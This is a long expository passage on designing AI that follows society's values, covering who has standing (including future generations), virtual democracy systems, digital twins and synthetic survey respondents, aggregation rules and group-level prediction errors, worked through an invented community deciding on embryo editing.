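Both the current and the reflective verdict refer to everyone affected, which leaves open who is affected. People have standing if their verdicts count. Baum treats who has standing as one of three decisions in designing any AI that follows society's values. The others are measurement, or how to find out what each person thinks, and aggregation, or how to combine the answers into one.

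Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI or to the public, because any procedure for making them needs a starting list of participants. A vote on who may vote likewise needs an initial list of voters. Women in the United States and other countries, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum uses this point against designers who follow the public's values to avoid making ethical choices of their own, since they have to make such choices anyway. The point is weaker against designers who think people should have a say in what affects them, because a designer who must draw up a list can still draw up a fair one. The invented community's list leaves out children, which is a large omission because about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

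One popular rule for drawing up the list is the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone whom a collective decision affects should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that a democracy must settle who its members are before it can decide anything democratically. Counting everyone whom the laws bind is not a simple solution, because some laws also bind foreigners in other countries. Whom a decision affects can also depend on its outcome. If the invented community forbids editing, no edited children will exist for the decision to affect. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and Goodin concluded that this would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything.

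Prediction is attractive partly because a model could include millions of people at little cost, while no town could hold a hearing that large. But the model would only estimate each added person's verdict, and its estimates would probably be worse for people less like those researchers had surveyed.

The political scientist Maija Setälä (2024) observes in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that the all-affected principle is about justice, whereas democracy is about self-government. The principle seems to make a person's weight depend on how much is at stake for them, which conflicts with political equality. It might give a deaf signer more weight than a hearing neighbour who will never use the technology, and somebody would have to judge how much more.

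Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volition of humankind as it exists when the AI starts. He thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, but he did not claim that his proposal removed their influence. He wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He later defended this starting point in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which counts all living people and leaves out animals and the dead. He argued that including animals would be hard to undo if it proved to be a mistake, whereas living people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. He also thought living people were the obvious group to agree on, because they can object if the designers leave them out.

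An unnamed commenter on the same page doubts that any group is so obvious. The commenter suggests that a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and that someone with many children might want to count the people who would have lived in future generations. The appeal to who can object is also a weak argument for fairness, because the organizers of the hearing could use it to justify listening only to the 43 people who came. Yudkowsky does include infants and tribes that have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, but that reason applies to future generations too.

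### Future generations

If only living people have standing, future generations depend on how much the living care about them. Baum expects the living to care too little, since most studies find that people value future events less than present ones. He argues that a system will probably neglect future people unless its designers give them standing at the outset.

Some philosophers deny that the all-affected principle requires this. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) argues that we will always affect them and should treat them with "reflective paternalism".

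Part of the difficulty is that a decision can change who is born. If it leads couples to have children at different times, different people will exist, and none of them can complain that they would have been better off under another policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *Democracy and Future Generations*, in Philosophy News, describes one reply, which is to assign rights to future people as a class rather than to individuals. Embryo editing is unusual because it alters an embryo that already exists, so a child who grew from it might reasonably say that the edit had harmed or helped them. The problem could still arise for their great-grandchildren, who might owe their existence to the edit.

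The decision can also change what future people value. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of the next 1,000 people would approve of editing if they grew up with it, and 40% if they grew up under a ban. Counting the 488 living people who approve, total support would be 54.4% after permission and 44.4% after a ban. Each decision would have majority support in the population it produced, so asking future people would not help the community choose.

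Someone could exploit this. A later paper by Baum, which GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarizes, considers how people might bias an AI's values by changing the society it learns from, for example through fertility policy. Embryo editing could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If the invented community had no deaf signers but were otherwise the same, support would be 486 of 980, or 49.6%, slightly higher than it is now.

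Future people supply no data and cannot correct a mistake about themselves. Setälä distinguishes two ways this can harm them. Misrepresentation is a mistaken or biased account of their interests. Negligence is a failure to take those interests seriously, which can happen because nobody raises them, officials don't look into the consequences, or the people in charge understand the interests but ignore them. Better information can reduce misrepresentation, but it may not sway a majority that is unwilling to make sacrifices for future people.

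An experiment at Kochi University of Technology in Japan in 2014 gives some evidence about negligence. The researchers put students into groups of three that played one after another, like generations, and each group chose between two sums of money to share. For the first group, option A paid 3,600 yen but cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen. Option B paid 2,700 yen and left the next group's options unchanged. In some chains of groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, although that member was still paid from the present group's money.

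Groups with such a spokesperson chose option B in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) without one. Of the other members who stated a final opinion, 54% preferred option B, compared with 28% of the members of groups with no spokesperson. Of the 33 spokespeople who gave a final opinion, 10 preferred the option that hurt the people they spoke for. The researchers warn that students may have done what they thought their professors wanted. There were also only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent.

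The spokespeople knew that later groups would want more money, so they could neglect those groups but could hardly misrepresent them. A spokesperson in a real town would have to guess what future people will want. Nobody knows, for example, whether people born in 2100 will regard inherited deafness as a disease, as a culture they were lucky to inherit or as something they have never encountered. According to Philosophy News, the philosopher Anja Karnein worries that people who speak for future generations could use the role to promote their own agenda, because the people they claim to represent can't contradict them.

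Setälä's own remedy is discussion among a varied group of living people, some of whom speak for future generations and have to defend their claims. In one Japanese exercise she describes, half of the participants took this role and wore special clothing. The others could at least challenge a claim that seemed self-serving. She is less confident that discussion can overcome negligence when future people's interests conflict with those of almost everyone present.

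Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, propose giving this part to generative AI. They use the term "AI Voice" for text, audio or video that such a system produces on behalf of those who cannot speak, including future people and the natural environment. A system may have voice rights, which allow it to contribute to a discussion, and decision rights, which allow it to take part in the final choice. The two combine into four roles:

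| Role | Voice rights | Decision rights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserving time on the agenda for absent groups |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Advising on how a growing city would affect wildlife |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Distributing conservation money by fixed criteria |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Arguing for wildlife on a conservation board and voting |

A consultant could be useful at the hearing on embryo editing even if it predicted nothing accurately. It might ask what would happen to schools that teach in sign language if far fewer deaf children were born, and the people there could judge whether the question was good. This would reduce the negligence that comes from nobody raising the subject. A collaborator's vote is harder to justify because its value depends on whether the system is right about what future people would want. A language model learns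 from what people have already written, so its account of someone born in 2100 reflects present-day ideas about that person.

Scheuermann and Aristidou acknowledge that decision rights raise difficult ethical questions, and they want stakeholders and experts to decide which rights a system receives. The stakeholders who matter most here do not yet exist, so living people would have to decide how many votes to give them.

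### How many future people to count

Suppose the community adds N future people to its 1,000 adults and counts everyone equally. Of the living adults, 488 approve, which is 12 short of half. Approval therefore passes if modelled support among the future people exceeds 50% + 12/N.

| Future people added | Modelled support above which approval passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.2% |
| 9,000 | 50.1% |

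With 9,000 future people and 1,000 living adults, the living could change the result only if modelled future support were close to 50%. At 56%, approval would pass even if every living adult objected, and at 44% it would fail even if they all approved. Each percentage point of modelled support would equal 90 votes, and no survey could show whether the model was a point or two out.

The choice of N can determine the result by itself. If the model predicted 50.5% future support, adding 1,000 people would bring total support to 49.7%, and adding 9,000 would bring it to 50.3%. An official who had seen the model's output could choose the N that gave the result they wanted.

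There is no natural point at which to stop counting future people. Nine thousand people would be only nine generations of a community that stayed the same size. Santos Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, notes that nobody knows how many future people there will be or who they will be, and that counting them equally over an indefinite future would give the unborn a supermajority. He concludes that equal representation of present and future people seems unfeasible. The community could instead reserve a fixed share of the total vote for future people, though somebody would still have to choose the share. Reserving a tenth would put the threshold at 60.8%, and reserving half would put it at 51.2%.

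Santos Campos proposes paying more attention to children, whose present interests partly overlap with those of people not yet born. He thinks representatives should recognize that they already represent children, but he does not want to give children the vote. Setälä cautions that children may be no more concerned about the distant future than adults are. Still, a model's predictions would be easier to check for children than for people not yet born, because researchers could ask the older children what they thought, and all of them could eventually say whether the model had been wrong about them. If the invented community had 250 children and counted them equally, approval would pass once more than 54.8% of the children were in favour.

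## Building a model of everyone's votes and combining them

Virtual democracy is a method for predicting people's verdicts and combining them, once somebody has decided which verdict to predict and whose to count. Researchers collect choices from people, fit a model to each person's choices, use the models to predict how those people would vote on a new case, and apply an aggregation rule to turn the predicted votes into one decision.

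### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should sacrifice. The data covered 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 choices each. The visitors were internet users from nearly 200 countries who found the site and chose to take part. The system gave each of them equal weight, although nobody had selected them to resemble any population, and it had no models of people who never visited.

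The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many pregnant women or dogs were in the group and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each visitor they estimated a weight for every number. An outcome's utility to that visitor is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and the model predicts a choice as follows:

Probability of choosing A over B = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

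Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of −1 gives 16%. The fitted weights are the ones that make the visitor's actual choices most probable.

A model of verdicts on embryo editing could work the same way. Suppose a designer describes permission, compared with a ban, by two features: fewer deaf children, and a risk of accidental damage to the embryo's DNA. A hearing adult with weights of 0.9 and −0.4 would have a total of 0.5, which gives a 69% probability of approving. A deaf signer with weights of −0.8 and −0.4 would have a total of −1.2 and a 12% probability. Neither prediction could reflect the effect on schools that teach in sign language, because the designer did not list it. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that their features are open to dispute,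 since they include gender and profession but leave out the probability of harm.

A car that is about to crash can't consult a million models, so the researchers averaged the weights of all the visitors into one set. The car would choose the option with the highest utility under those average weights. They proved that most familiar voting rules would accept this option as a winner. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose among those rules, but only because averaging has already replaced 1.3 million voters with one composite voter. Averaging can also produce a different result from a majority vote. If 60 people favour an option by 0.2 and 40 oppose it by 0.5, the average is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.08, so the composite voter would lean against an option that most people favour.

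In tests with two options, the composite voter made the same choice as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, so averaging lost little information. The researchers could not check whether the models were right about the visitors, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have decided together. In a separate test, they invented voters whose preferences they knew. Models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and those fitted to 100 choices 92.4% of the time. The real visitors had made about 14 choices each. The researchers expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across so many people, as random errors tend to, but this would not remove a bias in who visits the website.

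### Food-rescue stakeholders who trained their own models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues applied virtual democracy to a real organization with far fewer people. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect donated food and deliver it to organizations such as food pantries. Someone has to decide which organization gets each donation, and sending food where the need is greatest can mean a longer drive. Over a year, 23 people built models of their own views on this trade-off: three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organizations and six volunteers.

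For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives points by position. With five candidates, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on down to zero. The system then gives the charity's staff a recommendation with an explanation.

Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined algorithm fair. When tested on records of past donations, it distributed food more equally than human dispatchers had and was no less efficient. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted about 90% of choices correctly. However, Lee and colleagues also found that the method of building a model may influence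 the beliefs it records.

This is a favourable case for prediction, because the participants knew the subject, put in the time and could judge the models. But the system added no voters, since it modelled only people who had already taken part. It let those 23 people vote on many more donations than they could have considered one by one. The decisions most affected the people who eat the food, but they had no models of their own.

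### Synthetic respondents, digital twins and fine-tuned models

A model with fixed features can evaluate only options that those features describe. A language model can take a new proposal in ordinary words as input, so it can produce an answer about embryo editing even if nobody has designed features for that subject.

The simplest version is a synthetic respondent, a language model told to answer as, say, a 40-year-old deaf woman who signs. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose AI proxies for people who invest through mutual funds. They point out that synthetic respondents all share one underlying model. Predictions differ only because the descriptions differ. If the description gives only a person's group, the model will make the same prediction for all 20 deaf signers in the invented community, including the two who approve.

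Fulay and colleagues note that a system can either keep each prediction as a probability or round it to a yes or a no. This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a model is given only each adult's group and predicts the group's true approval rate for everyone in it. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct total of 488 yes votes. Rounding first turns the 100 organized supporters (90% approval) into yes votes, and the 880 members of the general public (45%) and 20 deaf signers (10%) into no votes. Predicted support then falls from 48.8% to 10%.

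A digital twin reduces this problem because it uses information about one particular person, such as earlier votes, survey answers or a long interview. The builder can include that information in the instructions to the model each time, or fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its internal parameters with examples of people's answers. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models for his Brazilian experiment, using volunteers' choices between random pairs drawn from 67 policies, together with details such as age, sex, location and political orientation. Fulay and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be more accurate but warn that it may make a model less general. A twin trained only on votes on environmental policy might predict poorly on embryo editing. Fulay and colleagues also recommend asking people again from time to time, which would have caught Yevgenievna's change of mind about cochlear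 implants if she had kept answering.

Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models on what individuals had written in group discussions. They evaluate such models by comparing the value of the final results rather than by checking whether the models copy a person's words exactly. Exact copying is too strict a test because many differences in wording have no effect on the decision. It can also be too lenient, because small errors may build up over several rounds of discussion.

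By this standard, how well a model represents people depends on how the decision is made. Suppose a model predicts that all 20 deaf signers in the invented community would disapprove, but two of them would approve. The error lowers predicted support from 488 to 486, and under majority rule the verdict is still no. If the community instead drew one person's verdict at random, the same error would lower the predicted chance of approval. Jarrett and colleagues' formal measure therefore takes the largest discrepancy across all the decision procedures under consideration.

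### Stand-ins for people who stay away

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that predictions could make up for low turnout. The researchers simulated 363 elections with more than 50,000 AI voters. Twenty-one used survey data from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American national elections. The other 342 used data from Aarau, a Swiss city whose residents voted in 2023 on how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. The Aarau simulations covered both that vote, which had 33 projects, and an earlier survey with five hypothetical ones.

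Each AI voter represented one real person. A language model received a description built from that person's survey answers, which in Aarau could include the kinds of project they preferred, and then filled in a ballot. To compare this ballot with the person's own, the researchers checked whether the AI voter had ranked each pair of options in the same order as the person, leaving out pairs the person had ranked equally.

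| Vote | Number of options | Average match with the person's own ballot |
|---|---|---|
| American elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 5.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in a two-way election, so 84.5% is a success. The Aarau figures are much weaker, even allowing for the number of options. If a person and an AI voter each picked three of the 33 projects at random, they would match on 3/33 × 30/32, or about 8.5%, of the pairs. If each picked two of the five survey projects at random, they would match on 30%. The exact benchmark depends on the type of ballot, but the AI voters in Aarau seem to have done no better than guesswork at reproducing individual ballots. They were also less consistent than people. When the type of ballot changed, people's choices agreed with their earlier ones 97.1% of the time, compared with 71–76% for four of the language models.

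The researchers then tested whether these imperfect stand-ins could still improve the overall result. They used the 252 people who had voted in Aarau and completed surveys before and after. From the survey answers they picked out likely abstainers, meaning people with low digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, recorded how far the set of winning projects changed, and put AI ballots in their place. They measured the improvement like this:

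Recovery = (match with stand-ins − match without them) ÷ (1 − match without them)

"Match" here means similarity to the result when all 252 people vote. If removing the likely abstainers reduced the match to 70% and adding stand-ins raised it to 85%, the stand-ins would have recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points lost, or half.

Stand-ins recovered part of the loss, and they worked better for likely abstainers than for voters chosen at random. With stand-ins for 94 of 126 less engaged voters, the recovery was up to 50% greater than for random voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with low digital skills and 25% for people with little trust. However, stand-ins for likely abstainers corrected the outcome of only 0.71 more projects on average than stand-ins for random voters.

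These results come from an aggregation rule called equal shares, which Aarau used in its real vote. It divides the budget equally among the voters, and each share can go only to projects its voter supported. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 people voted, so each controlled about 29 francs. A project costing 5,000 francs could win with 171 supporters who had not yet spent their shares. A tenth of the voters could therefore direct a tenth of the money. Under the more usual method, which funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out, a tenth of the voters may get nothing.

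Recovery was about 7.5% higher under equal shares and a similar proportional rule than under the usual method, partly because cheap projects need few supporters and tend to win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners under equal shares would still have won if 80% of the voters had stayed away. Majumdar and colleagues say this stability helps explain why the rule is resilient to AI errors. It also means that a result close to the human one is weak evidence that the AI ballots were right.

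The most serious limitation is that the "abstainers" had all voted, because the researchers needed their real ballots to know what the full result should be. Of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters, 12,607 did not vote, so there are no real ballots to compare with stand-ins for them. Someone with little interest in politics who still votes and fills in two surveys probably differs from someone who does neither. Majumdar and colleagues add that people who abstain deliberately might not want stand-ins, and they do not advocate replacing voters with AI. Their main recovery test used GPT-3.5, which is now old. Newer models may reproduce ballots better, but researchers would still have no ballots from real non-voters to test them against.

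### Simulated delegates for absent voters

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated votes in which people sometimes don't take part. Each absent voter has an artificial delegate that learns from that voter's own past votes instead of from a survey. The study used only simulated voters. A majority of 14 and a minority of 6 made 50 consecutive decisions, with five options each.

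Under voting rules designed to be fair over time, absences generally made the results less fair. Some voters waited longer for a decision they approved of, and influence became less equal. With delegates, most measures of fairness returned to about the level of full turnout, as long as voters were absent less than roughly half of the time. With more absences, the delegates had too few votes to learn from. Small minorities also waited longer than larger ones.

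The simulation was easier than real life in two ways. The simulated voters chose by weighing the features of each option, just as the delegates assumed they would. Majority and minority members were also equally likely to be absent, whereas the exclusion argument is about groups that stay away more than others.

One result counts against giving every absent voter a delegate. Under a simple count of approvals, the minority sometimes did better when turnout was low, because many majority members happened to be absent at once. Perfect delegates would have eliminated these occasional wins.

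### Aggregation rules and a persistent minority

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a fixed 51% of voters agree on everything and simple majority rule gives them every decision, leaving the other 49% with none. How a permanent minority fares therefore depends on the aggregation rule, and the four main options treat the 20 deaf signers in the invented community very differently.

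| Rule | Verdict on embryo editing | What the 20 deaf signers could expect over many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No, with 48.8% support | Influence only when everyone else is closely divided |
| Ten votes for each deaf signer | No, with 42.9% support | 17% of the votes, but no guarantee of winning anything |
| Proportional rule | Does not apply to one yes-or-no question | About one decision in 50 |
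| Veto for deaf signers | No, because 18 of the 20 object | Power to block changes, but not to obtain them |

**Weights by stake.** Some people have more at stake than others, and a rule can give them more votes. In the scheme that Fulay and colleagues propose for mutual funds, the fund multiplies each investor's predicted probability of approval by their share of the money invested, then adds up the results. If the invented community counted each deaf signer ten times, support would be (90 + 396 + 20) ÷ (100 + 880 + 200) = 506 ÷ 1,180, or 42.9%. The verdict would still be no, by a wider margin. If discussion raised approval among the general public to 50%, total support would be 53.2% with equal votes but 46.6% with the extra weight, so the extra weight would change the verdict.

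Investors' stakes are easy to measure in money, but nobody has a similar measure for people's stakes in a decision about deafness. Some of the organized supporters might carry the gene and want to have children. If the community also gave all 100 of them ten votes each, support would rise to 63.3%. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights of different groups should themselves be decided democratically.

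**Proportional rules.** Chandak and colleagues study rules for making a series of decisions. If a group of voters always agrees, these rules give it at least the same share of the decisions as its share of the voters. One of them, Phragmén's rule, reduces the later influence of people who supported a winning option, so people who keep losing gain influence over later decisions. If the 20 deaf signers agreed on everything, their 2% share would entitle them to one decision in 50.

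The researchers tested such rules with models built from the Moral Machine data. Individual visitors had made too few choices for accurate models, so the researchers fitted one model for each of 197 countries and counted each model's choices as votes on 100 decisions designed to produce disagreement. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of responses from every country. This model matched a simple count of the countries' votes in 84% of the decisions. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally among the countries. Training one model on carefully balanced data may therefore still produce something close to majority rule.

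Proportional rules don't have to make the majority much less satisfied. On real ballots from US general elections in California and Colorado, one such rule made voters' satisfaction more equal while barely lowering the average. That rule needs everyone's votes on all the questions in advance, which a set of predictions could supply. But every proportional rule leaves some incentive to misreport preferences, so people might train their digital twins to exaggerate.

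A single decision to permit or ban embryo editing can't be divided among groups the way a budget can. The community could treat it as one of a series of decisions that also covered cochlear implants, school places and interpreters. But these rules count every decision equally, so the deaf signers might win on a minor matter and lose on editing. If they did win on editing, 2% of adults would have overruled the rest on a law that binds everyone. Some people would call that fair turn-taking, while others would say that a serious question should be decided on its own merits.

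A community could also use proportionality to report opinions without deciding anything. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion policy. A language model wrote statements that might suit many of them and predicted how well new statements would express each person's view. The method then chose five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the participants. In a second sample of 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. With five statements, however, a group must make up a fifth of the population to be sure of being considered. In the invented community that is 200 adults, so the 20 deaf signers would need a list of 50 statements to have the same assurance.

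The strongest protection is a group veto, which would let a majority of the deaf signers block any permission for editing. Eleven people could then stop what the other 989 adults wanted, including hearing couples who would never use sign language. A veto also protects only against change, so if the schools had no interpreters, the deaf signers could not use it to get any. And if officials relied on predictions instead of asking the signers, the whole decision would depend on 20 predicted verdicts, so it would be essential to predict the signers' views accurately.

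### Choosing a jury of models

Jury learning makes the designer choose explicitly whose judgements to count. It was developed for tasks on which groups often disagree, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. A model learns to predict how each of many people would judge an item. The designer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system combines the predicted judgements of people who fit that description.

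A health ministry could do the same with the invented community, and the same perfectly accurate models could give different results depending on the jury it chose. On average, a jury of six deaf signers and six members of the general public would have 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3 members in favour of editing, or 27.5%. A jury of 12 organized supporters would have 10.8 in favour, or 90%.

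## Testing the prediction group by group

A model can come close to the whole public's verdict and still be badly wrong about a small group. Suppose a model of the invented community predicts that 60% of the deaf signers would approve of embryo editing, when only 10% would. This error adds ten approvals, so the model predicts that 498 of 1,000 people would approve instead of 488. A health ministry that compared the total with a survey would find an error of one percentage point and might well call the model accurate.

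Group error is the difference between a group's predicted and actual approval, measured for that group alone. It affects the total in proportion to the group's share of the votes:

Error in the total = Σ (group's share of the votes × group error)

For the deaf signers, that is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point. If the model also overestimates the general public's support by three points, and the general public has 88% of the votes, predicted support rises to 52.4%. This is much closer to the truth than the 65.1% support at the hearing, but it still gives the wrong verdict.

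| | Group error | Effect on the total with equal votes | Effect with ten votes per deaf signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized supporters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General public | +3 points | +2.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Deaf signers | +50 points | +1.0 point | +8.5 points |
| True support | | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Predicted support | | 52.4% | 53.6% |

The last column applies the earlier rule that gives each deaf signer ten votes. Predicted support rises to 53.6% instead of falling to 42.9%, because the extra weight multiplies the error along with the votes. A community that wants to give a small group more influence therefore needs a much more accurate prediction for that group than a community that counts everybody equally.

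Group errors can also cancel out. If the model got the general public right but underestimated support among organized supporters by ten points, predicted support would be 80 + 396 + 12 = 488, the true figure. The prediction for deaf signers would still be off by 50 points.

### Four tests of a model

Besides group error, researchers check whether a model can tell individuals apart. They use the correlation between predictions and real answers, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if the predictions don't help identify who will answer higher or lower. They also compare the spread of the predicted and real answers, since a model may make people look more alike than they are. Finally, they compare the model with one that receives only demographic facts such as age, sex and income, to see whether the additional personal data improve the predictions.

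A single accuracy score isn't enough to judge predictions about the 20 deaf signers, of whom 18 disapprove and two approve. A model that predicted disapproval for all of them would be right about 18 people, or 90%, but it would miss the disagreement among them. A model that predicted two approvals but picked the wrong two people would be right about only 16, yet it would have no group error and the right spread. The second model is better for counting votes, but neither is useful for telling an official what one particular deaf woman thinks, because neither can identify the two who approve.

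An even cruder baseline is to predict the public's average for every group. In the invented community, that average is 48.8%, which is exactly right for the public as a whole but 38.8 points too high for deaf signers. A model's group predictions are useful only if they are more accurate than this baseline.

### People compared with their own digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, applied all of these tests to a panel of Americans. They created a digital twin of each person by giving the language model GPT-4.1 that person's answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies, whose designs the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers compared their answers on 164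 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The paper later appeared in *Science Advances*. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the number of participants as 1,784.

| Test | Result for the twins | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals | 0.748 | 0.629 for random answers, 0.817 for people who answered twice |
| Correlation with the person's answers | 0.197 on average | 0 if twins could not tell people apart |
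| Spread | Too small in 154 of 164 outcomes | Equal to the spread of human answers |
| Average answer | Wrong by 0.35 standard deviations | About as good as asking ten people |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a score of 0.748 means that a twin's answer differs from its person's by about 1.5 points on average, while random answers differ by about 2.2. The figure for people who answered twice comes from different questions, so it is only a rough ceiling.

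The correlation is positive for nearly all of the outcomes, but weak. Squaring the correlation of 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation among people. The error in the averages is 0.35 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. That is slightly worse than one would expect from averaging the answers of ten people chosen at random.

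Twins that had all 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than models that had only 14 demographic facts, and they were no better at estimating the average. Their answers did, however, correlate better with those of their human counterparts. For a question about feeling a lack of control, the extra data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. Peng and colleagues also found that a conventional statistical model needed about 180 people's answers to the question it was predicting to match the twins' correlation. The personal data therefore helped mostly to predict who would answer higher or lower than whom.

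The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious habits. In the participation surveys, richer people also took part more in politics. A model with this bias would therefore tend to be least accurate for some of the people whom real processes already leave out, whereas the inclusion argument depends on predicting those people's views well.

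Two other weaknesses matter for a question like embryo editing. Correlations were particularly low for political outcomes, though there were only 12 of those. The twins' answers also tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control, and were more favorable to algorithms that screen job applicants than their human counterparts' answers were. If the same tendency extended to gene editing, it would raise predicted approval in every group. The published abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, lists five distortions: too little individuality, stereotyping, unequal accuracy, ideological bias and excessive rationality.

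### Larger errors for some groups

Researchers noticed early on that averages could hide such problems, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) recounts. Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models given a demographic description could partly reproduce some groups' answers. Santurkar and colleagues found in the same year that models reflected some groups' opinions poorly. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that averages could look right even when the variety of answers did not.

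The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins of its survey panellists in 2026. It gave a language model each panellist's demographic profile and earlier answers, and asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. In the invented community, that second fault would make a group with two dissenters appear unanimous.

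Verasight, a survey company that sells access to human respondents and so has an interest in the result, measured such errors in synthetic samples on common political questions in 2025. Its best samples came within four points of the right figure for the whole population. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. FlowingData, a statistics site that quoted the original findings, gives errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of President Trump. Some of the error for the smallest groups may be noise in the human figures, because a survey with only a few members of a group can't measure their views precisely.

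Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared ten surveys from the United States and Canada with the answers three leading language models gave as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. That crude method is 38.8 points wrong about the invented deaf signers. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for other people.

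Models don't always err in the same direction, so a ministry can't apply a single correction. Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups, whereas a system called THESEUS pulled Democrats, Republicans and independents all towards an even split, as Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports. Ratto found that models compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Nobody could tell in advance whether a model would make deaf signers' views too similar to those of their hearing neighbours or too different.

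Results for whole populations are sometimes better. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a British comparison in which synthetic data captured "central tendencies similar to real respondents" on subjects such as shopping and support for Ukraine. That may be enough for a company that wants the average shopper's opinion, but a public process that has to hear from minorities also needs accurate results for those groups.

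### Whether a prediction follows the person or the label

A digital twin is supposed to represent one person, but it may only repeat what its model associates with that person's group. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found a way to tell the difference in *Necessary for What?*. They gave language models the real answers of 1,000 Americans to eight questions from a Pew survey on economic inequality, with a demographic profile attached to each person's answers. The profile was the person's own in one version and that of someone else, chosen at random, in another. The models then predicted how each person had answered other questions in the survey.

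The result is clearest for income. People with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own shares or similar investments outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. When the researchers shuffled the profiles, the typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between people labelled with those two incomes, but by only 2 points between people who actually had those incomes. The predictions depended largely on the label rather than on the person's own answers.

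For investments, this does little harm as long as the label is right, because income does predict who owns shares. It works much less well for opinions. Given correct profiles, the typical model reproduced 76% of the real differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. A simple statistical model that had learned from other people's answers to the same questions reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes.

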